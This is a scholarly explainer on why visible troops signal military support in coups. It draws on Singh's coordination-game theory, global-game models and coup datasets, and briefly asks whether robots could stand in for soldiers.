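# Visible soldiers as a signal of military support in coups, and whether robots could send it

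## What a coup is and why undecided officers matter

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal and overt attempt by part of a state's elite, usually soldiers, to remove the sitting executive. Its familiar signs are troops and armoured vehicles around the presidential palace, the airport and the main broadcasting station. One school of research holds that these troops affect the outcome less by fighting than by leading officers elsewhere in the country to conclude that the armed forces back the plotters (the people who planned and launched the coup), so that those officers decline to resist. If plotters could send robots and drones instead of troops, onlookers might still conclude that the armed forces supported the coup, or they might suspect that the plotters had sent machines because too few soldiers would come.

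Coups have become rarer since the 1960s but still happen. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts 457 attempts in 94 states, of which 227 succeeded. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) reports eleven coups in Africa alone between 2020 and 2025.

### What counts as a coup

Scholars define coups differently. Powell and Thyne compared fourteen earlier studies, whose lists of coups included many events that were really insurgencies, street protests or rumours. They settled on criteria for a coup's target, perpetrators and tactics.

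The target has to be the chief executive. A handful of Nepalese police who revolted against their officers over bad food rations staged a mutiny, because they never challenged the prime minister. The perpetrators have to come from the state's military, security services or civilian government. This excludes revolutions and civil wars, in which large numbers of people with no ties to the government take part. It also excludes foreign invasions, so Powell and Thyne do not count the fall of Idi Amin, whom Tanzania's army drove from power in Uganda in 1979. They do count the 1953 overthrow of Iran's Mohammad Mosaddeq because Iranians carried it out, even though it would probably not have happened without the CIA.

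A coup attempt must be illegal and made in the open. When a Thai general bluntly advised his prime minister to step down in 2008, the pressure was legal, so it does not count. The definition excludes plots and rumours because they are not open, and because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. It does not require violence. Most coup attempts are bloodless, and setting no minimum death toll helps distinguish coups from civil wars. An attempt counts as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary.

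Political scientists distinguish coups from self-coups, or *autogolpes*, in which a sitting leader seizes extra powers. *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* opens with the example of Tunisia, where the elected president, Kais Saied, froze parliament in July 2021, dismissed the prime minister and then rewrote the constitution. Powell and Thyne excluded 52 such events from their list because the executive was the perpetrator, not the target. *A Coup at the Capitol?* (Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues, 2022) similarly argued that scholars' definitions of a coup fit the attack on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021 badly, because those definitions require an attempt against the incumbent. In 1639, however, the French scholar Gabriel Naudé used the word "coup" for the extraordinary measures that princes take to preserve their own authority.

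None of these criteria concerns equipment. A robotic seizure, meaning an attempt to take power in which machines do most of the visible work that soldiers usually do, is a coup by Powell and Thyne's definition if members of the state elite direct it against the executive. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* (2014) makes the fullest case that expectations decide coups, uses a narrower definition. It requires some part of the state's military, police or security forces to take part (cited in Anderson 2016, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*). A minister who tried to take the capital with machines but no soldiers, police or security forces could therefore meet Powell and Thyne's definition but not Singh's.

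Powell and Thyne defend their wider definition by observing that civilians in government often start a coup alone, and the military decides later whether it succeeds. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, for example, failed in 1962 because he could not win support throughout the military.

### The commander outside the plot

Undecided officers are commanders outside the plot who must choose a side, or wait, while the coup unfolds. For example, a regimental commander may learn at night that troops have surrounded the palace. The radio may be silent, or may carry a statement in the name of the armed forces. The commander does not know whether the president is free, how many units have moved or what the neighbouring garrisons intend, and everyone who phones to explain has a stake in what the commander believes. Singh calls this confusion the "fog of coup".

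In *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, her review of Singh's book for The Strategy Bridge, political scientist Beth Rabinowitz describes the problem his theory starts from. People on the spot can hardly tell whether a coup in progress has a chance, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Past coups offer them little guidance, since about half of all attempts succeed.

Waiting may not be safe either. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza (2026) builds a formal model in which the winners purge the losers, and finds that undecided officers then do better to move early than to let others take the risks. If real officers reason this way, small early signs of who is ahead could set off a rush to join that side. In the model, the effect is limited because officers will not join a junta they fear too much.

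Officers consider more than the risk of punishment. Those whom Singh interviewed in Ghana told him they did not want to put their soldiers in needless danger or start a firefight within their own army. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of them also said their politics had little to do with the side they took. Self-interest and responsibility for their troops led them to join the side more likely to win. This testimony calls for some caution, since an officer looking back has reason to describe a partisan choice as a prudent one. Still, it fits the low death toll of most coups, because if commanders join the likely winner early, there is nobody left to fight.

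Each commander must therefore guess what other commanders will do, while they are guessing about everyone else. A coup is a struggle between factions inside the military. In a 2016 interview with the radio programme On the Media, Singh complained that journalists obscure this when they report that "the military" has taken over. Talk of the military as a whole is part of the plotters' spin. The plotters may have a military consensus, a shared belief among officers that most of the armed forces accept the coup or will not oppose it. Or they may be a narrow faction, a group without support in most of the armed forces. An undecided officer badly wants to know which. Because a consensus consists of beliefs, a narrow faction can gain one if enough officers mistakenly think it has wide support.

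### A battle, an election or a coordination game

Singh's book compares three accounts of what decides the outcome of a coup. In one, a coup is a battle that the stronger and more competent side wins, and an undecided officer matters for the firepower he can add. Orbach associates this view above all with Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook*. Singh objects that the two sides belong to the same country and hope to govern it, so they are reluctant to use all the force they have. A side that starts to lose usually surrenders or flees.

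Singh's interviews are evidence against the view that a coup works like an election, at least for how officers in Ghana made up their minds. A historian once expressed that view when he told Orbach that the attempt to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944 was the last ballot in Nazi Germany, with only the generals voting. On this view, officers compare the plotters' cause with the government's and back the one they prefer, and the side with the most support should win.

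Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect others to do. He writes that "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted by the political science site Good Authority). The side that officers expect other officers to support wins, even if the other side is better armed or better liked. Little (2017), in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, formally models the military as many officers who want to join a coup only if others join too. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, turn a model of this kind into one that researchers can estimate from records of actual coups.

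A robot's value in a coup depends on whether the coup works like a battle, an election or a coordination game. In a battle, a robot that can hold a bridge as well as a platoon is as useful as the platoon. In an election, it adds nothing because it has no vote. In a coordination game, its value depends on what the officers who see it infer about other officers, which the robot's specifications don't determine.

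Several readers of Singh doubt that the pictures of a coup are so distinct. Orbach points out that in 1944 both the plotters and their opponents assumed that soldiers steeped in Nazi ideology would not follow a coup while Hitler lived. Ideology mattered there because each officer made assumptions about the other officers' beliefs. Rabinowitz's review in The Strategy Bridge suggests that plotters may be able to send a convincing message only where the population or the army already considers the regime illegitimate. Anderson adds that a country used to repeated, bloodless coups needs a different analysis from one like Chile, where Pinochet's coup broke completely with legitimacy.

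These objections narrow Singh's claim more than they refute it. Firepower, popularity and national habit all shape what officers expect one another to do. A commander may count tanks or weigh the president's popularity to guess how colleagues will act. The disagreement is about how far expectations can differ from these facts, allowing a weak and unpopular group to win by looking strong.

### Common knowledge

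To coordinate, each officer needs to hear that the plotters are winning and to know that the others have heard it too. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe gives an everyday example. Two co-workers are riding home, separated on a packed bus, when an acquaintance on the pavement shouts to them both to come for a drink. Each would like to go, but only if the other goes. If one of them hears the shout but cannot see whether the other heard it, the safe choice is to stay on the bus. Suppose she sees him look up but cannot tell whether he has seen her. She knows that he heard, but not whether he knows that she heard. He may well stay on the bus, so she stays too. If their eyes meet as the acquaintance shouts, neither has these doubts, and both get off.

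An officer who hears on a national broadcast that the army has joined the coup knows that every other commander has probably heard it too, but one who learns it by telephone can't tell whether the others have heard. Singh made this distinction in the On the Media interview, saying that Twitter spreads information well but privately, and that it was still unclear whether social media could change the course of a coup. Chwe had been more confident a year earlier, when he described Facebook and Twitter as prime generators of common knowledge.

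Nobody can think through an endless series of "I know that you know", but people seem able to judge when such knowledge exists, so the idea may still apply to real officers. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) tested how ordinary people do this in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*. Participants read stories in which two characters either witnessed an event together, such as a car crash, or learned of it more privately. They then rated how certain they were that the characters held beliefs about each other's beliefs, up to six layers deep. For events the characters had witnessed together, average certainty fell only from 87.7% for knowledge of the event itself to 72.5% for six layers. When asked a simpler question about beliefs of any depth, 63.3% of participants judged them justified after a public event, compared with 23.3% when one character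 had learned of the event without the other's knowledge.

People seem, then, to assume that an openly witnessed event creates all the layers of shared knowledge, and a column of troops on a main avenue is such an event for everyone watching. The 23.3% also matters because it means that people sometimes assume a shared understanding that does not exist, and an officer who makes that mistake may end up acting alone. However, the participants were judging fictional strangers, and their own lives did not depend on the answer.

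Shared expectations can be self-fulfilling. Chwe (2015), in *Elevating Common Knowledge*, imagines millions of people who would each like to join a march, but only if a million others march too. Nobody marching and everybody marching are both stable outcomes, because in each case people's expectations turn out to be correct. A coup can likewise succeed or fail with the same weapons and the same private opinions. If the undecided officers all expect the rest to support the plotters, each has good reason to do so too, and the plotters win. If they all expect the rest to stay loyal, the coup collapses.

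This is why plotters tend to claim victory early. Singh told On the Media that such claims are usually premature. But commanders who believe the junta is in charge support it and suppress opposition to it, which can make the claim true within a day. Doubt can also defeat a junta. By Singh's account, the Soviet junta of August 1991 had more force than its opponents but gave way because its members had come to doubt that their troops would obey.

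Undecided officers know that plotters have this motive. A narrow faction and a united army would both announce that they had won, so an experienced commander learns little from the announcement alone. Singh found the Turkish attempt of July 2016 unconvincing partly because a newsreader delivered the plotters' statement and no officer put his name to it. Singh argued that people believe a general who shows his own face because they assume he would not do it unless he thought he could succeed.

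## The coordination game worked through

How sure an undecided officer needs to be that the plotters will win depends on what he stands to gain and lose. Suppose he gains b if he joins a coup that succeeds, loses k if he joins one that fails, and gets 0 if he stays out. The gain might be a promotion, and the loss prison or a firing squad. If he puts the chance of success at p, joining is worth on average

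pb − (1 − p)k.

This is more than 0, so that joining beats staying out, only if

p > k/(b + k).

The fraction on the right is the joining threshold. If b = 1 and k = 3, the loss is three times the gain and the threshold is 3/4, so the officer joins only if he thinks the coup has more than a 75% chance of succeeding. If b = 3 and k = 1, the threshold falls to 1/4, and he joins if he thinks the chance is above 25%.

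Giving "staying out" a payoff of 0 whoever wins understates its risk. If victorious plotters also punish officers who stood aside, with a penalty of d, the threshold drops to k/(b + d + k). With b = 1, k = 3 and d = 2, it falls from 75% to 50%, even though the officer's opinion of the coup hasn't changed.

### Two outcomes from the same facts

The officer's estimate of p depends mostly on what he expects his colleagues to do. Let regime strength be the share of potential participants who must join for the government to fall, and suppose every officer knows it is 40%. If each officer expects all the others to join, success looks certain, which clears the 75% threshold, so they all join. If each expects nobody else to join, failure looks certain, so nobody does. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, as it is for Chwe's marchers.

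Both outcomes are stable, because no officer can do better by changing his choice alone. Better rewards or lighter punishments do not remove either outcome, since 100% is above any joining threshold and 0% is below it. Both outcomes also remain possible at any regime strength between 0 and 100%. Expectations stop mattering only if the government is so weak that it would fall even if no undecided officer joined, or so strong that it would survive even if they all did.

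According to Rabinowitz's review in The Strategy Bridge, Singh's own analysis uses a slightly different game, the "battle of the sexes", in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. In an illustrative coup version, with payoffs that are not Singh's, one officer favours the plotters and another favours the president. Each gets 2 if both back the side he prefers, 1 if both back the other side, and 0 if they back opposing sides. The officer who favours the plotters should back them if he thinks there is more than a one in three chance that his colleague will, while the officer who favours the president should back the plotters only if he thinks that chance is more than two in three.

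Politics therefore affects how much evidence each officer wants, but even a loyalist should join the coup if he is 80% sure that his colleague has. Unlike the simpler game, this one also treats staying loyal as a gamble, because an officer who resists alone does as badly as one who rebels alone.

### The global game

A theory that allows two outcomes cannot predict which coups will succeed. Economists have dealt with this by using global games, which are coordination games where each player has slightly different private information about the regime's strength instead of knowing it exactly. This usually leaves one predicted outcome. Baker and colleagues fit a global game to coup records and call its players "citizens", but note that the players could equally be military officers.

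If the gain b is zero or less, nobody attempts a coup. If b is positive, an attempt begins, and all the officers decide at the same moment whether to join.

Nobody observes regime strength, θ, directly. Everyone knows that the strength of governments like this one follows a bell curve, and they know its average and spread. Each officer also receives a private signal x, which equals θ plus his own random error, typically of size σ. For a colonel, the signal might be what he gathers from the mood in the mess and a call from a friend in the capital. A low x suggests a weak government.

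Officers then follow a cutoff rule, joining if their reading is at or below some value x\* and staying out if it is above. The share who join is the share whose readings fall below the cutoff:

A = Φ((x\* − θ)/σ),

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the government is weak, more officers get low readings and join, and the plotters also need fewer of them. So there is exactly one strength, θ\*, at which the share who join equals the share the plotters need. Governments weaker than θ\* fall and stronger ones survive.

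It remains to find the cutoff. An officer whose reading is exactly x\* must be indifferent between joining and staying out, so he must put the chance of success at exactly k/(b + k). This condition and the previous one together fix both x\* and θ\*. Baker and colleagues set k to 1, so that b measures the gain relative to the loss, and show that as the errors shrink towards nothing

θ\* = b/(1 + b).

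With b = 1, the government falls if the plotters need half of the officers or fewer. With b = 3, it falls if they need three-quarters or fewer. For other values of k, the threshold is b/(b + k), so the table can also include the case from the start of this section.

| Gain b | Loss k | An officer joins if he puts the chance of success above | The government falls if the share of officers needed is below |
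|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 25% | 75% |

The two percentages in each row add up to 100, but one is a belief that each officer must hold and the other is a fact about the government. In the top row, where the plotters need 30% of the officers, the coup fails even though all the officers would gain if they all joined.

Near the cutoff, small differences in the government's strength have large effects. Suppose b = 1 and k = 1, the officers start with no idea of the government's strength, and their estimates are typically off by five percentage points. About 84% of the officers join if the plotters need 45% of them, but only about 16% join if the plotters need 55%. An observer who saw only the result might think the first government had been hated and the second popular, when the two were almost equally strong.

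### Why small doubts settle the outcome

Tiny errors can remove one of two stable outcomes. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, credit the argument for this to Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme. It is a chain of reasoning that starts from the extremes.

With b and k still equal to 1, an officer joins if he thinks success is more likely than not. Some officers may get readings so low that they expect the government to collapse without help, and they join whatever they think their colleagues will do. An officer with a slightly higher reading is less confident of a collapse, but he knows that colleagues with lower readings will join, so he joins too. The next officer up can count on all of them, and so on. Similar reasoning works downward from the highest readings. Officers whose readings suggest an unbeatable government stay out regardless, and those with slightly lower readings stay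 out because they expect too many colleagues to do so. The two lines of reasoning meet at 50%, which leaves only one sensible response to each reading.

Neither chain can start when everyone knows that the strength is exactly 40%, because then no officer would join or stay out whatever the others did. Private errors change this even when they are very small. An officer who reads 40% knows that his colleagues have read something close to 40%. But some may have read 42%, and they must allow for others who have read 44%. Continued far enough, this reasoning includes officers whose readings are extreme enough to settle their choice whatever the others do. Everyone may therefore know the government's strength almost exactly without it being common knowledge.

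Few officers would reason like this during a coup, and Morris and Shin show that they do not have to. An officer whose reading sits exactly at the cutoff cannot tell how it ranks against everyone else's. To him, the share of colleagues with lower readings, who will join, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The chance that at least θ\* of them join is therefore 1 − θ\*. Setting this equal to the joining threshold k/(b + k) gives θ\* = b/(b + k). An officer who estimates the government's strength, treats every level of support as equally likely and picks the better option will make the same choice as one who has worked through the whole chain.

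### Why public signals weigh more

Officers might try to reduce their uncertainty by telling one another what they know. Morris and Shin consider two players who can announce their private readings before they choose. Honest announcements can work if a player who stays out gains nothing from the other's joining. If he does gain, he will want to encourage the other to join even while staying out himself, so the other has no reason to believe him. Many officers during a coup are probably in this position, because they would benefit from the new government but would rather someone else took the risk of installing it. Other officers therefore have little reason to trust their assurances over the telephone.

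Evidence that everyone can see is different, and its effect is larger than its accuracy alone would justify. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, measure the difference in a model where each person chooses a number that should be close to the truth and also close to what other people choose. The weight on matching others is r, and the weight on matching the truth is 1 − r. Each person sees one public signal, with accuracy α, and one private signal, with accuracy β. (Accuracy here means one divided by the variance of the error.) The public signal's share of the total weight in each person's choice is then

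α/(α + β(1 − r)).

If nobody cares about matching others, r is 0, and a public signal and an equally accurate private one each get half the weight. If people care equally about being right and about matching others, r is 0.5 and the public signal gets two-thirds. At r = 0.9, it gets about 91%.

The reason is that the public signal is a better guide than my private one to what other people think. If the two signals are equally accurate, my best estimate of the truth gives my private signal half the weight. My estimate of what other people think gives it only a quarter, because they have not seen it, and my estimate of what they think others think gives it an eighth. The public signal gets the remaining weight each time, so the more I care about other people's choices, the more I rely on it. Morris and Shin call this an overreaction, but each person is responding correctly to everyone else.

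The drawback of a public signal is that an error in it pushes everyone the same way, whereas errors in private signals tend to cancel out across a large group. If the public signal happens to exaggerate the plotters' support, a whole officer corps can overestimate that support at once.

Joining a coup is a yes-or-no choice, so the two-thirds figure should not be applied to real officers, but the reasoning still holds. In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin make the same point about public news when people choose whether to act, because each person learns something from the news about what the others now believe.

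An officer's position in the army may also matter. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) extends this kind of model to people who want to match their own contacts, and finds that better-connected people put more weight on the public signal. Their contacts are also trying to match contacts of their own, and the public signal is the only information they all share. By this reasoning, a staff officer who deals with every garrison would react more strongly to a broadcast than the commander of an isolated post, even if the staff officer has better sources.

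Strong public signals can also bring back the two outcomes that private doubts removed. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list this among the main criticisms of the approach. The single outcome depends on private signals being accurate enough compared with public ones, and public information that comes from the players' own behaviour, such as market prices, can undo it. In Baker and colleagues' model, a single outcome requires the typical private error to be no more than about 2.5 times the spread of what everyone believed beforehand. In a coup, the closest equivalent to a market price would be the sight of units changing sides. The prediction of a single outcome is therefore less secure after an event in full view of all the officers than while they rely on rumours and private calls.

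### Coups survived and crowds in the square

A government's history is also public. In Little's model, it is common knowledge that a regime that has survived a coup attempt is fairly strong. Officers may then refrain from rebelling, however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others to refrain.

The global game helps explain why. Suppose that b = 1 and k = 1, and that a government survives an attempt that would have toppled any government needing half of the officers or fewer. Everyone now knows that the next plotters will need more than half. No officer can still believe that the government would collapse unaided, so the chain of reasoning that began with such officers cannot start. If anger in the barracks later raises b to 9, then by the formula alone, any government needing up to 90% of the officers would fall. But if the officers all expect one another to sit still, sitting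 still remains the right choice for each.

Little's model has other equilibria in which officers attempt coups later, so surviving once does not guarantee a regime's safety. The model provides several reasons why new regimes are especially prone to coups. It also implies that once a regime has survived its early turmoil, the conditions that should predict coup attempts can have an ambiguous effect. Discontent among officers is therefore a poor guide to coup risk on its own, because discontented officers may be waiting until they have reason to think the others will act.

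A large protest could supply one. Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, present a model in which citizens decide whether to protest and elites decide whether to stage a coup against the same leader. Each group has its own coordination problem. The protest pools what many citizens privately know about the government and turns it into a public signal for the elites. Tyson later described the link as purely informational, since the crowd can affect the coup without storming anything if elites can infer the government's strength from the crowd's size.

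Elites overreact to protest in this model for the same reason people overreact to any public signal. Casper and Tyson expected free media to strengthen the effect, since an officer who sees a crowd on television can assume that his colleagues have seen it too. They report that protests do have a larger effect on coups in countries with free media. *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty*, a study of protests and coups between 1951 and 2005, likewise argues that protests help plotters coordinate. But it also gives other reasons protests might lead to coups, including that foreign governments become less likely to punish the new leaders. A link between protests and coups could therefore appear in the data even if officers learned nothing about one another from the crowd.

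### Whose support counts

Every participant counts equally in the global game above. In Capozza's model, an actor's weight instead comes from arms, command and proximity, and numbers add nothing by themselves. An armoured battalion an hour from the palace could matter more than several infantry battalions on a distant border, and a crowd of civilians would have no weight.

Regime strength is then the share of the weight that the plotters need. A handful of commanders may hold that share between them, so an undecided officer should care most about what those few will do. The weighting also separates the strength that soldiers in the streets add from what other officers learn by seeing them. A thousand unarmed conscripts in the main square would add nothing to the plotters' strength in Capozza's model, but an officer elsewhere might still learn from their presence that somebody with authority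 had sent them. An armed machine, by contrast, could add weight with no supporter behind it.

Capozza also disagrees with Baker and colleagues about how coups begin. In Baker and colleagues' model, an attempt takes place whenever the gain is positive, whatever the chance of success. In Capozza's, plotters choose when to act, and they do so as soon as the chance of success reaches the joining threshold, k/(b + k), where it justifies the risk of execution. The success rate of coups therefore reflects how plotters weigh gain against loss and shows very little about the governments they attack. In Powell and Thyne's data, almost exactly half of all attempts succeeded, which would mean that plotters regard the gain and the loss as about equal.

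Capozza's account explains why the success rate has barely moved while attempts have become much rarer. If governments had grown stronger and plotters had kept attacking at random, a larger share of coups should have failed. The account is also the more natural description of how conspirators behave. If it is right, researchers cannot infer the strength of governments directly from coup outcomes, which makes Baker and colleagues' estimates harder to interpret.

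In Capozza's model, fear of purges pushes undecided officers to join a coup sooner, but this helps plotters only while purges are easy for them to carry out. Capozza also finds that selective terror protects governments, while indiscriminate terror brings them down. One possible reason is that an officer who may be purged whatever he does has less to lose by joining a coup, so his threshold for joining is lower.

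### Doubtful assumptions

Officers in the global game all choose at once, but real officers choose over hours or days and watch the early movers. The first few decisions can therefore matter far more than the rest. In the game, if officers' errors are vanishingly small, either everyone joins or nobody does. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and also estimate a version with larger errors, in which some officers misjudge the situation and end up on the losing side.

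Officers in the model also know how reliable their information is, which is hard to believe in what Singh calls the fog of coup. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) shows that when people do not know this, more of them choose whichever action has a constant payoff. Information that they know to be poor can instead bring back multiple outcomes. In the simplest coup game, the action with a constant payoff is to stay out, so uncertainty about reliability should help the government. But staying out is no longer safe if the winners punish it, and then it is unclear whom the uncertainty helps.

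In Baker and colleagues' model, the government only stands or falls. Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, lets it respond by making an attack more burdensome for the attackers. If potential attackers read nothing into the response, it works as the formula predicts, and fewer governments fall. If they treat it as a sign of the government's strength, only governments of middling strength add defences, because the weakest would gain too little to justify them and the strongest do not need them. Attackers who see the added defences conclude that the government is not among the weakest, and they hold back. Many different levels of defence can have this effect, so the model no longer predicts a single outcome.

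Lukyanov adds that a heavy police presence can look like fear and invite a bolder attack. This fits common sense better than it fits the paper's equilibrium, in which visible defences end the attack. In a real capital, both readings are plausible, and an officer watching loyal troops surround the palace may not know whether they show strength or fear.

Those loyal troops have a coordination problem too. *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability* (Tyson and Smith 2018) models opponents who decide whether to rebel and supporters who decide whether to defend the government or desert it. The government survives if its own capacity and the support it receives together outweigh the rebellion. Its strength therefore depends partly on expectations, since each supporter's willingness to fight depends on what the others are expected to do. If supporters matter enough to the government's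 survival, more than one outcome is again possible.

This game seems closer to an actual coup than the one-sided game, and it makes public signals even more powerful. Tyson and Smith find that both groups respond to public information to the same degree, even if one has much better private information. A general with good reason to think the president is secure may still give way after an alarming broadcast, because he depends on people who know only what they heard on the radio.

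Finally, people may not play the game as the theory predicts. Baker and colleagues cite two laboratory studies of global games. Heinemann (2024) found only limited support for the predicted outcome. Helland and colleagues (2021) found that a simpler account, in which people think only a few steps ahead about what others will do, often fitted participants' behaviour better. Officers could reach the cutoff without long chains of reasoning by using the shortcut that Morris and Shin describe, but this doesn't show that they actually do.

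Suppose an officer thinks just one step ahead and assumes that half of his colleagues will join. If his information is good, he joins when he believes the plotters need less than half of the officers and stays out when he believes they need more. Larger rewards or harsher punishments hardly affect his choice, although in the global game they determine which governments fall. He would change his mind if he had reason to expect more or fewer than half of his colleagues to join.

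## Evidence that expectations decide coups

It is hard to find out whether officers choose sides by guessing what other officers will do, because nobody records a commander's expectations during a coup. Singh's *Seizing Power*, the most thorough study of this question so far, combines a list of 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000 with some 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) counts 238 of those attempts as successful.

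Most of the interviews concern Ghana, where Singh examined seven attempts between 1967 and 1981, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. The book groups them by their leaders' rank. Senior officers led the attempts of 1975 and 1978, the middle ranks led those of 1967 and 1972, and the lower ranks led two in 1979 and one in 1981. An eighth case, the Soviet attempt of August 1991, is a harder test because the military's top leaders backed it and it still failed.

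### Reluctance to fight

Singh attributes the low death toll of coups to the Ghanaian officers' reluctance to risk their soldiers' lives for the losing side. But deaths could also be low if coups were battles, because a commander who saw that he had too few tanks would surrender. The death toll suggests that officers usually foresee the outcome and avoid a pointless fight, but it doesn't show whether they base their forecast on weapons or on what they expect other officers to do.

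The pattern of bloodshed in coups is more informative. According to Orbach, Singh concluded that coups from the middle and lower ranks are more likely to lead to bloodshed and civil war. The coordination theory explains this by the difficulty a captain has in convincing the whole army that he has won. Some units believe him and others don't, so they end up fighting each other. If junior plotters' only disadvantage were having fewer weapons, one might expect them to lose quickly instead.

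The theory also holds only if officers care more about avoiding a fight within the army than about who governs. Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, identifies this as the assumption the whole model depends on. The interviews support it for Ghana. In an army whose factions expect to be massacred if they lose, officers might fight on against poor odds, and a convincing show of support for the plotters would achieve much less.

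### Rank, weapons and influence

Sutton points out that the statistical part of Singh's case relies on two patterns. Coups are more likely to succeed if their leaders hold high rank, and the outcomes of a country's coups are related over time.

Singh sorts coups into three levels. Generals usually lead coups from the top. Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who command the army's fighting units, lead coups from the middle. Enlisted soldiers, non-commissioned officers and junior officers up to captain lead coups from the bottom. The chance of success rises with rank, which Singh attributes to influence. A general has connections throughout the army and more control over what other commanders hear, so he can more easily make them think the outcome is settled. Low-ranking officers can still succeed. Jerry Rawlings was a flight lieutenant when he took power in Ghana in June 1979.

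Sutton objects that high rank may simply bring more hard power. If generals win because they control more troops, the pattern supports the view of a coup as a battle.

In a newer dataset of 477 military coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, Albrecht and colleagues sorted the attempts by the leaders' place in politics instead of by rank alone. "Elite officers" are political insiders, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff, heads of the armed services and members of ruling juntas. "Combat officers" are all other plotters, including generals with no share in political power. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, and combat officers in 29%.

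The two ways of sorting coups often give different results. Albrecht and colleagues found that 49 of their combat officer coups had a general among the plotters and 40 of their elite officer coups had none. Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt led a combat officer coup in 1952, when he was a colonel outside the political elite, and an elite officer coup in 1954, when he held a seat in the ruling junta and pushed aside General Naguib.

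These figures count against the simplest version of the battle theory. If success depended on the soldiers under a leader's direct command, the colonels and majors who run the fighting units should do better than a defence minister, who has no battalion of his own. But the elite group also includes the heads of republican guards, who may command the best-placed troops in the capital, and chiefs of staff, who can order whole divisions to move.

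A general's divisions move only if their colonels obey, and each colonel's obedience depends partly on whether he expects the others to obey. The general's firepower therefore depends partly on other people's expectations, and a dataset that records only his position cannot separate the two. If his weapons carried out his orders whatever the colonels thought, his firepower would not depend on their expectations.

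Two further explanations for the gap involve neither weapons nor influence. One is that the coups differ in what they threaten. Albrecht and colleagues describe elite officers' coups as power struggles within a ruling coalition that usually leave the regime in place, and combat officers' coups as challenges to the regime itself. A finance minister who expects to keep his job under the defence minister has less reason to resist than one who expects a captain to jail the entire cabinet.

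The other is selection, because plotters choose when to act. Suppose they move as soon as their chance of success reaches the joining threshold, k/(b + k). Elite officers' success rate of 76.4% would then mean that they regard the loss as about 3.2 times the gain, while combat officers' rate of 29% would mean that they regard the gain as about 2.4 times the loss. This is at least plausible, because a chief of staff already has a good position and can wait for a safe opportunity, while a captain has further to rise. Poor odds have not deterred combat officers, who made 36 of the 54 attempts since 2000, a slightly larger share than in the period as a whole.

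The rank pattern is well established and fits the coordination theory. But it is ambiguous evidence for that theory, because it would probably appear in some form even if expectations played no part.

### What earlier coups teach

Singh explains the link between past and present outcomes in a similar way. Officers more readily believe a new coup will succeed if they remember successful ones, and are quicker to doubt it if they remember failures.

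An alternative explanation is that some countries have weak governments, which fall again and again. Singh's analysis uses fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time and so remove permanent differences between countries. This rules out permanent weakness as the whole explanation, but a country could still have a weak decade in which several coups succeed for the same reason.

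In her review for The Strategy Bridge, Rabinowitz doubts the mechanism itself. She argues that if a respected new officer leads the attempt, colleagues can easily blame earlier failures on the previous plotters' incompetence. The best answer comes from the theory of common knowledge. An officer may think highly of the new leader and still hesitate, because he knows that everyone else also remembers the last failure and he can't be sure they share his opinion of the leader. This makes the pattern understandable, but only testimony could establish that officers actually reasoned this way.

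### Ghana in 1967

Rabinowitz's sharpest objection concerns one of Singh's own cases. In 1967, plotters tried to overthrow the National Liberation Council, the junta that then ruled Ghana. By Singh's account, they came close because they controlled the messages that other officers received, and the resulting confusion discouraged senior officers from opposing them. The attempt collapsed when mid-level officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters. Rabinowitz concludes that loyalty mattered more than messaging, and finds it odd that Singh presents the case as support for his theory.

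In Singh's defence, a theory has to explain why the attempt nearly succeeded as well as why it failed. Senior officers had the authority to crush it but held back. Neither the battle theory nor the election theory easily explains why, unless those officers secretly sympathised with the plotters. Singh's theory also concerns undecided officers, and it allows for some who will resist whatever they expect others to do. The global game also includes such people, who stay out of the coup however many others join.

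That defence saves the theory but weakens it. If a handful of committed loyalists can end a coup after the plotters have won the contest over information, expectations did not decide the outcome in 1967, although they may have decided how long it took. The loyalists may have acted because they had come to expect the coup to fail, but explaining every act of loyalty this way would make the theory impossible to refute. It is safer to conclude that a show of wide support can paralyse the undecided but still leave plotters exposed to a few committed loyalists.

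Rabinowitz also objects to the choice of cases. The 1975 case was a self-coup, in which Ghana's military ruler centralised power and removed other officers. Scholars do not generally count such events as coups, and she sees little support for the theory in it. She also criticises Singh for leaving out several failed attempts against Rawlings's junta in its early years, which may have failed because the junta was popular. These attempts would have been a fairer test than the self-coup, because the election theory explains them so naturally. A supporter of the coordination theory could reply that popularity works by shaping what officers expect of each other.

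Singh discusses one coup attempt that failed despite widespread popular support, Hugo Chávez's attempt to overthrow Venezuela's President Pérez, and attributes the failure to a garbled message. If that reading is right, popularity was not enough in Venezuela. Chávez's case and the attempts against Rawlings suggest different conclusions about how much popularity matters, and neither settles the question in general.

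### Berlin, Tokyo and the limits of the sample

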